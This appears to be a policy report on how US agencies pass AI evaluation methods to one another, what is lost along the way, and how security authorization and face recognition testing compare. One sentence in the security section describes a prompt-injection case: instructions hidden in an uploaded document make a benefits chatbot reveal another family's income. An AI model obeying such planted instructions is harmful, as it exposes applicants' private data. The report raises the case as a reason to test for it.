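# How AI evaluation methods spread between government agencies, and what gets lost

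## Evaluation methods, the agencies involved and how practices spread

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, is taking public comment until February 22, 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating "uplift". Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system's help than without it. An agency that adopts the guide will use its own staff to run a test it did not design, and it may have to decide for itself what counts as a bad result.

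These handovers matter because governments now use AI widely and few agencies have the expertise to test it well. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI in at least one area of government. Officials who want to know how such a system behaves might copy another agency's method, be ordered to use it, or accept the results of a test that someone else ran. In each case they want assurance, which is the evidence and argument that a system is fit for a stated use. Testing supplies only part of that, and a test that gave good assurance in one agency can give very little in another.

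### The parts of an evaluation method

An evaluation method is a repeatable way of finding out how an AI system behaves. The system might be a chatbot that an agency plans to put on its website to tell people whether they qualify for food assistance. A method has five parts: the question asked, the procedure, the materials and access, the people who run it, and what happens when a system fails.

Because "Is the chatbot accurate?" is too vague, the staff first narrow the question to how often the chatbot tells eligible people that they do not qualify. They choose this error because a family that believes the answer may never apply. If the chatbot tells ineligible people that they do qualify, a caseworker will probably catch the mistake when they apply.

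The staff invent 300 cases of eligible applicants, put each one to the chatbot, and have two caseworkers mark every answer independently. If every answer is right, the staff can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, provided that the invented cases resemble real ones. This is because, if the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* right answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

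The materials are the cases and an answer key that follows this year's income limits. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule is called a benchmark. The staff keep this one private, as a held-out test, so that the vendor cannot train the chatbot on it. They also need access to the chatbot as the public will use it, with its instructions and reference documents attached, because the model may answer differently without them. The people needed are caseworkers who know how the rules treat a student or a man with irregular earnings, and someone who can do the arithmetic above. The consequence, agreed in advance, is that a named official will stop the launch if the test shows an error rate above 1%.

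Now a housing agency asks for the test and receives a file of questions. The income limits in the answer key are wrong for housing, which somebody will probably notice. Other losses are harder to see. If the housing staff cut the set to 60 cases to save time, a system with an error rate of nearly 5% could still get a perfect score, and the report would still read "100% correct". If contractors with no casework experience mark the answers, they will pass wrong answers that sound plausible. If no official has the power to delay the launch, the score won't affect it.

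### Who writes, runs and checks the tests

NIST writes measurement standards and technical guidance, most of it voluntary. It also houses the government's main center for testing advanced AI models, which has had three names. It was the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). In September 2026 President Trump ordered executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). That autumn the center took its current name, which appears on NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It is called CAISI below.

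The center's official description as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing and research stayed almost word for word the same after its latest name change. Its work is directed toward companies. A NIST (2026) overview lists five focus areas for CAISI, including the secure deployment of American AI and competition with China, but none of the five mentions helping other agencies test what they buy. An agency that wants to use a CAISI method on its own chatbot will probably have to do some of the adapting itself.

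The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, writes the rules on AI that civilian agencies must follow. The General Services Administration (GSA) buys software and services for other agencies and runs some shared reviews of these products. The Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office issues guidance on testing. Since 2025, the department has also called itself the Department of War. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign intelligence and sets security requirements for the government's most sensitive computer systems. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies for Congress. Inspectors general do similar work inside individual agencies and report to both the agency's head and Congress.

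Only some of these bodies have authority over others. OMB can give orders to civilian agencies, and defense officials can give orders down their own chain of command, but neither NIST nor the NSA can make the other adopt a test. Auditors can embarrass an agency into changing its practice but cannot force it to.

### Why one agency takes up another's method

Diffusion is the spread of a practice from one organization to others, where one adoption makes the next more likely. Political scientists have mostly studied the diffusion of laws. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) tracked three types of antismoking policy across the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000 and found evidence for four mechanisms. It uses cities "learning" or "competing" as shorthand for what mayors, council members and bureaucrats do, and this report uses the same shorthand for the people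 in agencies.

Under learning, officials look at whether a policy worked elsewhere and adopt it if it did. Shipan and Volden could not readily observe success in each city, so they used how broadly other cities in the same state had adopted the policy as a proxy. They defend this choice by arguing that antismoking laws proved effective and that cities rarely repealed them. They concede that without such a record, it would be harder to say what anyone had learned. This matters for AI testing because a test can be popular for years before anyone checks whether the systems that passed it behaved well in use.

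Economic competition works through spillovers. A city council may hold back from a smoking ban if it fears that diners will drive to the next town, and it may adopt a neighbor's rule if both gain from uniformity. Agencies do not compete for customers in this way, but they depend on the same vendors, who would rather pass one common test than six different ones. The nearest equivalent is therefore pressure toward tests that vendors can reuse.

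Imitation means copying another government in order to look like it. It differs from learning in that officials focus on who adopted a policy rather than on the policy itself. Shipan and Volden compare imitation to a child jumping off the garage roof because an older brother did. In their statistical analysis, they treated it as a sign of imitation when a city adopted a policy after its nearest larger neighbor had.

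Coercion in the American system runs mostly from the top down. The threat of losing federal highway money, for example, pushed states to lower speed limits and raise drinking ages. In the smoking study, however, Shipan and Volden expected coercion to make city laws less likely, because a state law would make them redundant or forbid them. An OMB instruction is more like the highway case, since its purpose is to make agencies act.

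Shipan and Volden also found that larger cities were better at learning and less prone to imitate, and that the effects of imitation faded sooner than those of the other mechanisms. A department with its own laboratories may resemble the large cities, and a small benefits office the small ones, though the analogy between a city council and a federal bureau is loose. Shipan and Volden expect learning to lead to good outcomes, while competition can produce bad ones, imitation may bring in policies that do not fit, and coercion is unlikely to give the best result. Their hypotheses concern who adopted what and when, so these expectations rest more on reasoning about motives than on measured results.

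Twenty-five years earlier, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell (1983) had given an overlapping explanation in *The Iron Cage Revisited*. They argued that organizations in the same field grow alike because of coercive, mimetic and normative pressures. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, retells their example of WNET, a public television station in New York. WNET relied on federal money that the Reagan administration had cut, so it felt coercive pressure not to upset critics in Washington. Mimetic pressure leads organizations to copy their peers, especially in uncertain times. Normative pressure comes from professions, as people with similar training move between employers and bring their habits with them. Consultants advised WNET to replace its small autonomous departments with a more top-down structure, and it came to resemble other broadcasters.

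Coercive pressure corresponds to Shipan and Volden's coercion, and mimetic pressure to their imitation. Normative pressure has no direct counterpart among their four mechanisms, but it may be too important to leave out of an account of AI testing. The people who know how to test a model form a small profession, and when one of them moves to another agency, they can bring a method with them without any official deciding to borrow it.

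### How a practice arrives without its substance

An agency can adopt a test without changing how it works. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described this pattern in 1977 and called it decoupling. They argued that organizations need legitimacy as well as efficiency, and gain it by adopting structures that courts, funders and the public regard as proper. Those structures follow general rules that fit badly with particular cases in daily work, so managers keep the structures and the work apart. They leave goals vague, avoid close inspection and trust staff to make things work. Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling most where outsiders find the product hard to judge, as with schools.

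AI assurance is hard to judge in just this way. Meyer and Rowan thought organizations would try to minimize inspection because it disturbs people's confidence in one another, but with AI testing, inspection is itself the practice the agency must be seen to adopt. They did not conclude that decoupling is always harmful, since a public commitment can bind people to act in good faith behind the scenes. An agency that first adopts a test for show might therefore end up with staff who take it seriously.

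*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, people don't do what their organization promises, as when the housing agency requires staff to test the chatbot and nobody does. In means–ends decoupling, people follow the policy but it doesn't achieve its purpose. The staff run all 60 cases on time and file the report, but the chatbot still turns eligible families away because the cases never covered the situations it handles badly. Bromley and Powell argue that scholars had concentrated on the first kind, although the second is now more common and more consequential. They say it leads organizations to build ever more complicated internal structures to monitor what they cannot clearly measure, to remain in permanent reform, and often to divert resources from their main work.

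Checkbox compliance, in which an agency meets the wording of a requirement without doing the work that gives it value, can take either form. The remedies can also conflict. A rule-writer who worries that agencies will skip a test will prescribe it in detail and check that they followed the instructions. But when nobody knows exactly which tests predict good behavior, that detail prevents a competent agency from adapting the test to its own system.

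*Learning from Abroad* (2000), by the political scientists David Dolowitz and David Marsh, gives three reasons why a policy borrowed from another country can fail. A transfer is uninformed when the borrower knows too little about how the policy worked where it came from. It is incomplete when the borrower leaves out elements that made the original succeed, and inappropriate when the borrower pays too little attention to differences between the two settings.

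The chatbot test can fail in any of these ways. The transfer is uninformed if housing staff have heard only that the food agency "red-teamed" its chatbot (had testers act as adversaries and try to make it fail) and schedule an afternoon of trick questions under the same name. It is incomplete if they get the question file but not the caseworkers or the stop rule. It is inappropriate if all five parts arrive intact but the housing chatbot's main danger is a different one, such as giving out a tenant's address. An inappropriate transfer is the hardest to catch from paperwork, because every item on a checklist would be present.

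### Telling diffusion from resemblance

Two agencies with similar test documents may have borrowed from each other, but they may also have reached the same obvious answer to a shared problem or received the same order. In 2026, for example, agencies began writing "super intelligence" because the president told them to, although Giella notes that some still write "AI". Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate. Its appearance in different agencies' documents that autumn does not show whether those agencies exchanged evaluation methods.

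Das and Guha found this problem on a larger scale. They studied public AI registers, the lists in which governments disclose the AI systems they use, with 8,368 records covering 72 countries. For each register, they noted which of 23 possible fields it had, such as the responsible organization, the risks or the way to appeal. They then compared every pair of registers using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of fields both have divided by the number at least one has. It runs from 0 (no shared fields) to 1 (identical sets). Across 120 pairs, it ranged from 0.21 to 0.85 and averaged 0.53.

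Registers created around the same time should look more alike if governments were copying whatever template was current, but Das and Guha found no significant convergence. Pairs adopted within two years of each other had an average similarity of 0.540, compared with 0.504 for the rest. When Das and Guha randomly shuffled the adoption years among the registers, the gap was at least as large about 18% of the time. The registers did not group clearly by region either. Chile's and Colombia's were the most similar pair, but the next most similar pair was Mexico's register and a database that covers Europe.

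This is also weak evidence against copying. The number of registers is small, and a government that borrows a template may rework it until the resemblance fades. Das and Guha argue that similar schemas cannot by themselves establish borrowing, and that a shared form can spread without producing similar designs. To identify a mechanism, they argue, researchers need evidence of relationships between adopters, such as a directly borrowed template, technical assistance, a shared professional network, or a record of the designers' reasons for their choices. For AI tests, that evidence could be a citation, a contract, an employee who changed agencies, or a mistake in one agency's test that reappears in another's.

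The registers also show that agencies can leave much of a detailed form blank. The US inventory had the most fields, 21 of the 23, including the only one on appeals. Only the US and French registers had a field for external evaluation. But on average, agencies had filled in only 54.9% of the available fields in the US inventory, the lowest rate of any register, while Argentina's register had five fields, all complete. Counting fields therefore makes the US register seem more informative than it is. An empty field does not prove that nobody tested the system, and 44.6% of the US entries described systems still in development, some of which may have had little to report.

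### What each mechanism predicts

The mechanisms imply different losses, so they can be checked against actual transfers. The predictions below extend the theories to AI testing, and neither the political scientists nor the sociologists made them in this form.

| Why the agency adopts the test | What should arrive | What should go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from results | The question and procedure, with the reasons behind them | Private or classified materials that the first agency cannot share |
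| Competition, including pressure from shared vendors | A portable procedure and a report that suppliers can reuse | Questions specific to the agency, and strict consequences |
| Imitation of a prestigious agency | The name, the format and the announcement | Skilled people, and the reasons for the design |
| Coercion by a higher authority | Whatever the order specifies, by the deadline | Effort that the order does not specify or nobody checks |
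| Professional norms | Skill and judgment, carried by people | Authority to stop a launch, and the method itself once they leave |

Timing should help to distinguish imitation from learning. If the smoking study is a guide, imitation should follow soon after a leading agency's announcement, whereas officials who are learning have to wait for results. They also need to be able to see those results, and agencies that test for national security risks often keep theirs secret. A receiving agency may then have little to go on except the sender's reputation, which pushes it toward imitation even if its staff would rather learn.

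Shipan and Volden's ranking seems most open to doubt on coercion. An agency that borrows a test voluntarily can leave out the stop rule, and has a strong reason to when a launch date is near. Only someone with authority over the agency can attach consequences to a failed test, so a mandate might preserve the part of the method that voluntary borrowing loses. Studies of mandatory standards in other fields help to test this possibility. Evidence that the stop rule survived would be a system that the agency delayed, changed or dropped after a bad result. An agency with no such case may have bought only good systems, but outsiders have little reason to assume that it did.

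## Computer security authorization, the model for AI approvals

A US agency may not run a computer system until a senior official has signed an authorization to operate, a statement accepting the system's security risk. Over more than twenty years, officials have largely standardized the authorization process across civilian, defense and intelligence agencies. AI products such as chatbots now go through the same process as payroll databases, although officials designed it mainly to guard against break-ins, breakdowns and leaks.

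### The steps to a signature

NIST's *About the Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) divides the process into seven steps. Suppose the food assistance chatbot can also look up an applicant's case. The agency first prepares, for example by deciding which officials will answer for the system. Staff then categorize the chatbot by how much harm would follow if someone stole or altered its data, or if the service went down. They rate that harm low, moderate or high. Next they select controls, which are safeguards such as login rules and encryption, from a NIST catalog called Special Publication 800-53. The rating gives them a starting set, which they adjust to their own risks.

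In the fourth step they put the controls into operation and document how each one works. Assessors then check whether the controls are in place, operate as intended and produce the desired results. A senior official reads the findings and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the official accepts the risk, the chatbot can launch. Staff monitor it from then on, because people keep finding new flaws in software that has already passed.

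An official in this process can therefore stop a launch. But the official has wide discretion, and none of the seven steps sets a score at which they must refuse approval.

### Bringing civilian and defense rules together

The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA), which Congress updated in 2014, required every agency to run a security program and test its controls at least once a year. But the law left military and intelligence systems largely outside civilian control. GAO's *Information Security* (2010) traces this division to a 1981 law that exempted certain defense purchases from GSA's oversight. NIST's standards were mandatory for ordinary civilian systems. For national security systems, such as those that handle intelligence or control weapons, the Committee on National Security Systems, chaired by the Defense Department, set the binding rules. The Defense Department,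 the intelligence agencies and the NSA also had their own approval processes.

All these processes included risk assessments, tests of controls and a formal sign-off. But the Defense Department and NIST had separate catalogs that listed similar controls in different formats, and agencies appeared to interpret levels of risk differently. Officials who were unsure how to read another agency's results sometimes repeated the entire approval.

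Defense and intelligence officials began aligning their processes in 2006, and two years later they were working on six documents that mirrored NIST's. In spring 2009 they agreed to build on NIST's publications instead. A joint task force led by NIST had published three common guides by June 2010. Because NIST had no authority over national security systems, the Committee on National Security Systems issued its own instruction applying NIST's catalog to them, with amendments. NIST and the committee kept their separate legal powers while using mostly the same text.

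Some practices also moved in the other direction. The task force strengthened a control on how information flows between systems at the suggestion of national security staff. The guide to the approval process needed few changes, because the task force judged that NIST's framework and the defense version already contained the same concepts. The transfer was unusually easy because the agencies' approaches differed mainly in format. Even so, officials told GAO that applying the common guidance to national security systems could take several years, because so many critical systems needed reauthorization. The two sides still categorized systems differently, and agencies had no measures of their progress.

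### The complaint about binders

While the rules were converging, critics argued that agencies were mostly producing paperwork. Agencies repeated the approval process, then known as certification and accreditation, every three years. At a hearing in October 2009, the paperwork for a single State Department system sat on a dolly in the room, and Senator Thomas Carper put the cost of the process at about $1.3 billion a year across the government (transcript in Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *More Security, Less Waste*, 2010).

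John Streufert, the State Department's chief information security officer, testified that the department had spent $133 million on these studies over six years. They covered 150 major systems and came to 95,000 pages, or 50 feet of shelf. That is about $1,400 a page, or nearly $890,000 a system. Carper's figure for three years of State's reports was $38 million, a lower annual rate, so the two totals may cover different work. Streufert objected that the reports went out of date within days and could give readers a false sense of security, not that they were wrong when written.

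Vivek Kundra, the federal chief information officer, agreed that there was too much paperwork but defended its purpose, which was to make the people responsible for a system think about its risks and backups before launch. Kundra said the mistake was to let those checks replace monitoring the system once it was running.

Gregory Wilshusen of GAO also said that agencies mostly measured compliance because OMB asked them to in its annual reporting rules. OMB asked whether an agency had a control but not how well the control worked, which encouraged means–ends decoupling.

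### How iPost scored and graded offices

State supplemented the binders with iPost, a program that collected security data from the department's computers and turned it into scores. Streufert brought the idea from the US Agency for International Development, where he had tried something similar. He said measured risk there fell by two-thirds in six months. iPost was fairly cheap to start, since about 80% of the information came from tools that State already used to manage its machines.

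Streufert described the routine to a House subcommittee in *Federal Information Security* (2010). Scanning tools checked every computer and server on the network at least every 36 hours for eight kinds of problem, and twice a month for unsafe software settings. Each day iPost recalculated which problems staff should fix first. Each month, senior managers received a grade from A+ to F for their organization.

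The scoring rule appears in GAO's *Information Security* (2011). Every weakness carried points, and more points meant more risk. A computer's score was the sum of its points across ten components, such as missing patches and outdated antivirus files. An office's score was the average per computer, which allowed State to compare large embassies with small ones. Here is how the rule would work in an imaginary office with ten computers and four faults:

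| Fault | Rule | Points |
|---|---|---|
| One software vulnerability of the highest severity | Up to 10 each | 10 |
| One critical patch not installed | 10 each | 10 |
| One standard program missing | 5 each | 5 |
| One password 70 days old, on an account that needs no smart card | 1 for each day past 60 | 10 |

The faults total 35 points, or 3.5 per computer. If the staff repair the vulnerability, the average falls to 2.5. They would get the same credit for having one employee change a password, which takes a minute. In an office of 100 computers, the same four faults would average 0.35, although an intruder may need only one of them to get in.

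GAO questioned where these weights came from. For vulnerabilities, State had started with standard severity scores from a public database and used a formula to spread them further apart, but it had not adjusted them for its own network. State officials acknowledged that they had not fully considered the threats the department faced, their likelihood and the harm they could do.

The scores seemed to influence people's work. Of 40 State officials whom GAO surveyed, 31 looked at iPost at least once a week, and more than half found the letter grades very or moderately helpful in setting priorities. One official treated an A as a sign that he could turn to other tasks. State was supposed to send a warning letter to any site graded C- or below for three months in a row, but it did so inconsistently. In the year to March 2010, 62 of 483 sites got a letter. Six others should have got one but did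 not, and 33 of the 62 missed at least one further letter they were due.

### What the 90% fall measured

Streufert reported that measured risk fell by nearly 90% at overseas sites and 89% at domestic ones in the first year of scoring, which ended in July 2009. Scores then stayed fairly stable, and the department decided to make the same grades three times harder to earn. Wilshusen told the Senate hearing that the system showed promise, but that GAO had no evidence on whether the data were accurate.

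GAO's later audit found that State sometimes curved scores to be fair to its offices. If local staff could not fix a weakness, State assigned the points to the office that could. Responsibility for some overseas computers also passed to domestic units. Each of these changes could improve an office's score without making any computer safer. Moving points between offices cannot by itself explain a fall in scores at both overseas and domestic sites, but curving might explain part of it.

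The scans also missed many machines. GAO reviewed 120 weekly vulnerability scans at 15 sites in summer 2010 and found that only 7% had checked every Windows computer. Another 28% of the scans reached fewer than 40% of the site's Windows computers. The reason was often mundane, such as a computer being switched off.

State had anticipated this and added 5 penalty points to a computer's score after 15 days without a scan, and 1 more for each further week. The penalty takes another five weeks to reach 10 points, the score for a single vulnerability of the highest severity. Because State eventually deleted old results for computers it could not scan, a computer with several serious flaws might score better if it went unscanned. However, these missed scans came a year after the reported fall, so they are not evidence of how complete the data were in 2008 and 2009.

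iPost scored only Windows computers. It left out about 5,000 routers and switches, as well as matters such as physical security that scanning tools could not check. GAO concluded that it gave an incomplete view of risk. The department's chief financial officer, James Millette, replied in a letter quoted in Nextgov's *GAO raps State's computer security monitoring program* (2011). Millette wrote that securing every area was "impossible and impracticable", and that the program was meant to set priorities.

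This defense has some merit. When State invited people to break into its network as a test, 80% of their successful attacks used known vulnerabilities, the kind iPost counted. GAO also accepted that staff were finding and fixing weaknesses faster than before. So the program probably made State's Windows computers safer, but the 90% figure counts points removed and is weak evidence of how many attacks failed as a result.

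Grades also could not fix some weaknesses, because a local administrator can install a patch but cannot replace old equipment without a budget. In 2023, GAO found that the department still needed to replace 23,689 hardware systems that had reached the end of their supported life. Some of its operating system software had passed that point more than 13 years earlier.

### From one department's program to a government-wide one

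Other agencies admired iPost before GAO had audited it. The NSA gave the State team an award in 2009, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) based a model design for security monitoring partly on the team's work in 2010. DHS then set up Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, a program that supplies monitoring tools to civilian agencies. Its estimated cost through 2031 is $10.9 billion, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2020).

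DHS pays for the tools at first, and agencies pay to keep them running. Contractors called integrators install them. The tools search an agency's network for hardware, software, unsafe settings and known vulnerabilities. They send the results to the agency's dashboard, and summaries go to a federal dashboard with a common risk score. OMB requires agencies to report through the federal dashboard. The system State had built around its own data thus came to other agencies through contractors, and they had to use it.

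In 2020, GAO examined the program at the Federal Aviation Administration, the Indian Health Service and the Small Business Administration. None of the three had effectively met all the key requirements, and all had faulty hardware inventories, on which the program's other checks depend. Late purchases are unlikely to explain these problems, because GAO chose agencies that were further along in acquiring the tools than others in their groups.

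At one of the agencies, the tools gave at least two identifiers to about 40% of the devices in one part of its network. If that part had 1,000 devices, the inventory would list at least 1,400, and the agency's risk score would be wrong too. The Indian Health Service knew which hardware belonged to which system, but the format of its records made them hard to load into the tools, and it lacked the staff to convert them. The Small Business Administration had not deployed the software inventory tools because they made its devices crash.

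GAO warned that its findings could not be generalized to other agencies, but they suggest that agencies adopting State's approach through the DHS program had less control over the accuracy of their data than State had. State's staff had tried out iPost in a pilot and reported inaccuracies, which the department then worked to correct. The DHS program gave agencies tools, a dashboard and a score, but some complained that they could not resolve problems directly with the contractors.

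The program still helped. All three agencies reported better tracking of their hardware, including devices they had not known about. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that by 2025 DHS had carried out all six of GAO's recommendations to it, and that officials at 22 of 23 large civilian agencies said the program had helped reduce their exposure to attack. Officials at seven agencies said poor data still hampered their annual security reports and required manual corrections. Twenty-one agencies had not fully put in place the functions for network security and data protection. Most of this evidence comes from GAO's survey of officials, which is weaker evidence than a measured drop in successful attacks.

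### Reusing another agency's approval

Under reciprocity, one agency accepts another's security assessment instead of repeating it. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* lists encouraging reciprocity as one purpose of the common framework. Reciprocity can save money and the time of security assessors, who are scarce. If ten agencies buy the same product and each spends what State spent on an average system, they will pay nearly $9 million over six years, much of it to learn the same things.

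But an assessment describes a system in a particular setting. If the food agency's assessors find that a chatbot vendor encrypts its data properly, the housing agency can probably rely on that finding. It cannot rely on those assessors to know which housing agency employees can read tenants' files, so its own official must still sign for the risks of using the chatbot there. Reciprocity also depends on trust. Agencies that repeated each other's approvals before 2009 did so because they did not understand the results well enough to rely on them.

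The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which GSA runs, applies this idea to cloud services. A cloud company usually hires an independent assessor to test its service against NIST's controls. Agencies can then review the resulting file and issue their own authorizations without repeating the tests. Most commercial chatbots, including those that agencies buy through GSA, are cloud services, so FedRAMP has become an important route for AI into government.

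The arrangement has weak points. The company being tested pays the assessor, who may want its business again. A busy official who receives a shared file may also treat the product as approved for every purpose. And the file takes so much time and money to prepare that some companies may decide not to sell to the government.

GSA began a redesign called FedRAMP 20x in 2025 and continued it in 2026. It aims to replace much of the written description with automated checks whose results agencies can see more often. State made the same change when it moved from binders to iPost, with the same strengths and limits. Automated checks can stay current, unlike a three-year report, but they cover only what the tools can reach, and a company or agency may start working to raise its score rather than improve its security.

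### What the AI overlays add

An overlay is a ready-made adjustment of NIST's control catalog for a particular kind of system. In August 2025, NIST proposed a series of overlays for AI, including ones for generative AI assistants, predictive models and AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. Such overlays can direct assessors to security questions an ordinary review might miss, such as who can tamper with a model's training data, who can copy the model and what an agent could do with its permissions. Agencies can use the overlays within their existing approval process.

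NIST designed its computer security authorization framework to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, along with people's privacy. A footnote adds that organizations "may also choose to consider" the risks that arise when a system affects how individuals behave. This limits the framework as a model for AI approvals, because an agency can complete the process without examining those effects.

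A security review would cover some of the food assistance chatbot's failures. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in an uploaded document to make the chatbot reveal another family's income, and an assessor using an AI overlay would have good reason to test for this. But if the chatbot tells an eligible family that they do not qualify, every security control could still pass, because nobody has broken in, no data have leaked and the service is running normally.

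A security authorization does not assess how often this happens, whether it happens more in Spanish than in English, or whether the chatbot flags uncertain answers. Later security monitoring is unlikely to reveal these things either. If the vendor updates the model, the agency's tools may record the new version number, but staff will not know that the error rate has risen from 1% to 5% unless someone runs the 300 test cases again. Since April 2025, OMB has required civilian agencies to test AI uses with significant effects on people before deployment, as part of a separate set of minimum practices.

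## Facial recognition tests, from the laboratory to the street

NIST has tested face recognition software for years and publishes the results, so an agency buying the software can look up how often it makes mistakes. Airport screeners, immigration officers and police all use such software, but their work differs from the laboratory test. Because of these differences, software with a tiny error rate in the test can still lead to a wrongful arrest.

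### How NIST tests an algorithm

Face recognition software reduces each photo to a set of numbers and compares two sets to produce a similarity score. Someone chooses a threshold, and the software reports a match when the score reaches it. A false match occurs when the score for photos of two different people reaches the threshold, and a false non-match occurs when the score for two photos of the same person falls below it.

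Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* explains how NIST measures these errors. The false non-match rate at threshold *T* is the share of comparisons between photos of the same person that score below *T*. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between photos of different people that score *T* or higher. A developer could get either rate down to zero by setting the threshold low or high enough, so neither rate means much alone. It is more useful to compare the algorithms' false non-match rates when all of them have the same false match rate.

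NIST tests facial recognition software on two tasks. In one-to-one verification, the software checks whether a traveler's face matches their passport photo. In one-to-many search, it looks for a face in a database, as when police have a picture of a thief but no name.

Developers send NIST compiled software that its staff can run but not read. The staff run it on photos they keep private, which makes this a held-out test. In one edition of the search test, the main set had 26.6 million portrait photos of 12.3 million people. Smaller sets held webcam images, side views, and pictures by amateur photographers and photojournalists. Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), nobody may enter anonymously, and NIST publishes each result under the developer's name. The program, since renamed the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, runs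 continuously, and each developer may submit a new entry as often as every four months.

### The case for one shared test

Few agencies have 12 million photos of faces or the staff to run software from dozens of companies on them. With NIST's tables, a small police department can compare vendors on the same photos, and a company cannot quietly drop a bad result.

The results have also become very good. In July 2024 the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of searches for people who were in the database, at a set false positive rate, according to ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). The French company IDEMIA reported in August 2026 that it had cut its errors on visa photos by more than 40% since its 2025 entry, according to ID Tech's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026). New companies keep joining. Biometric Update's *Iris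 ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes a round with two first-time entrants and new software from half a dozen returning developers.

NIST credits its regular public tests with having "fostered improvements in the state of the art". That is plausible, since vendors advertise their rankings and a poor one could lose them sales. But machine learning improved greatly over the same years, so it is unclear how much of the progress the tests caused.

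Vendors that supply several agencies can show the same NIST test result to every customer, but NIST leaves each customer to decide what error rate is too high.

### Why a search is harder than a check

Suppose each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, independent of the others. If officers search a database of *N* faces for someone who is not in it, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ᴺ.

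| Faces compared | Average number of false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 12 million | 12 | more than 99.99% |

Software that almost never confuses a traveler with the person in a stolen passport will, at the same threshold, nearly always return at least one wrong person when it searches a database the size of NIST's. An agency can compensate by raising the threshold. To keep the chance of a false match at 1% in a search of a million faces, it needs a false match rate of one in 100 million, and at that setting the software will miss more of the people it should find. NIST therefore measures searches separately, and a buyer should not judge a search product by its one-to-one score.

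Real comparisons are not independent, because some people have close lookalikes. Identical twins are the extreme case, and NIST has a special demonstration track for them. A low average rate can therefore hide a much higher risk for someone whose twin or brother is in the database.

The share of matches that are wrong also depends on how many of the people scanned are in the database. Suppose a system returns a wrong match for 1% of people who are not in the database and finds nearly everybody who is. If officers scan 1,000 people and 900 are in the database, they get about 900 right matches and one wrong one. If only 10 are, they get about 10 of each, so about half the matches are wrong. The software's error rates are the same in both cases, so its laboratory score would be the same too.

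NIST's main set of photos consists of reasonably well-controlled portraits, while an officer on a street may have a blurred picture of somebody turning away. NIST's smaller sets include some poorer images, but an agency would have to check whether they resemble its own. The harm from an error also depends on what the officer does next. An airport screener who gets no match can look at the passenger's ID again, but a police officer who gets a wrong match may handcuff someone.

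### Testing the whole machine at the airport

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that screens air passengers, uses a machine that photographs a traveler and compares the picture with the one on the traveler's ID. Travelers may decline. The DHS science directorate tests such machines as complete systems, with cameras and people, at a site in Maryland. Members of the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights visited the site while preparing *The Civil Rights Implications of the Federal Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024).

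The directorate tested TSA's technology in 2023 and 2024 with more than 1,600 volunteers and found it highly accurate, according to Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025). This kind of test can reveal failures that NIST's cannot, such as a camera that takes poor pictures of tall people. In this respect, it is closer to the trial in which the food assistance chatbot had its instructions and documents attached.

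The directorate's test is much smaller than NIST's. If a machine recognized all 1,600 volunteers on one try each, the directorate could say with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about 0.2% of the time. For a group of 100 volunteers, the limit would be about 3%. NIST can measure far rarer errors but doesn't test live cameras, so an agency needs both kinds of test.

The directorate found that one algorithm in a TSA system worked between 88% and 97% of the time, depending on people's skin tone, race, gender and age, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems*. TSA added a manual photo step in response. It may have helped the test lead to this change that the testers and users belonged to the same department and were working on the same machine.

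Accuracy alone does not make a system fit for use, because a system that matches faces well can still protect the images badly. Neither NIST's tests nor those with volunteers in Maryland measure that protection. GAO concluded in a 2020 audit that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which runs similar checks at the border, was not fully safeguarding travelers' privacy, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition audit shows U.S. Customs has some privacy and notification work*. The audit made no recommendations to TSA, whose program was at an earlier stage. By September 2026, the DHS inspector general had reported a "significant weakness" in how TSA's technology protects passengers' data and classified the details. Cope and Ladun (2026), in *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial*, object that this affects millions of travelers.

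### Mobile Fortify

Since May 20, 2025, officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), also part of DHS, have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people they meet. An officer photographs a face, fingerprints or an identity document. The phone sends the images to CBP, whose systems compare them with government records and return possible matches with biographical details. The app moves face recognition from a checkpoint, where passengers present an ID and can decline, to the street. In its preliminary privacy review with ICE, CBP acknowledged that the app collects images without notice or consent, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight*.

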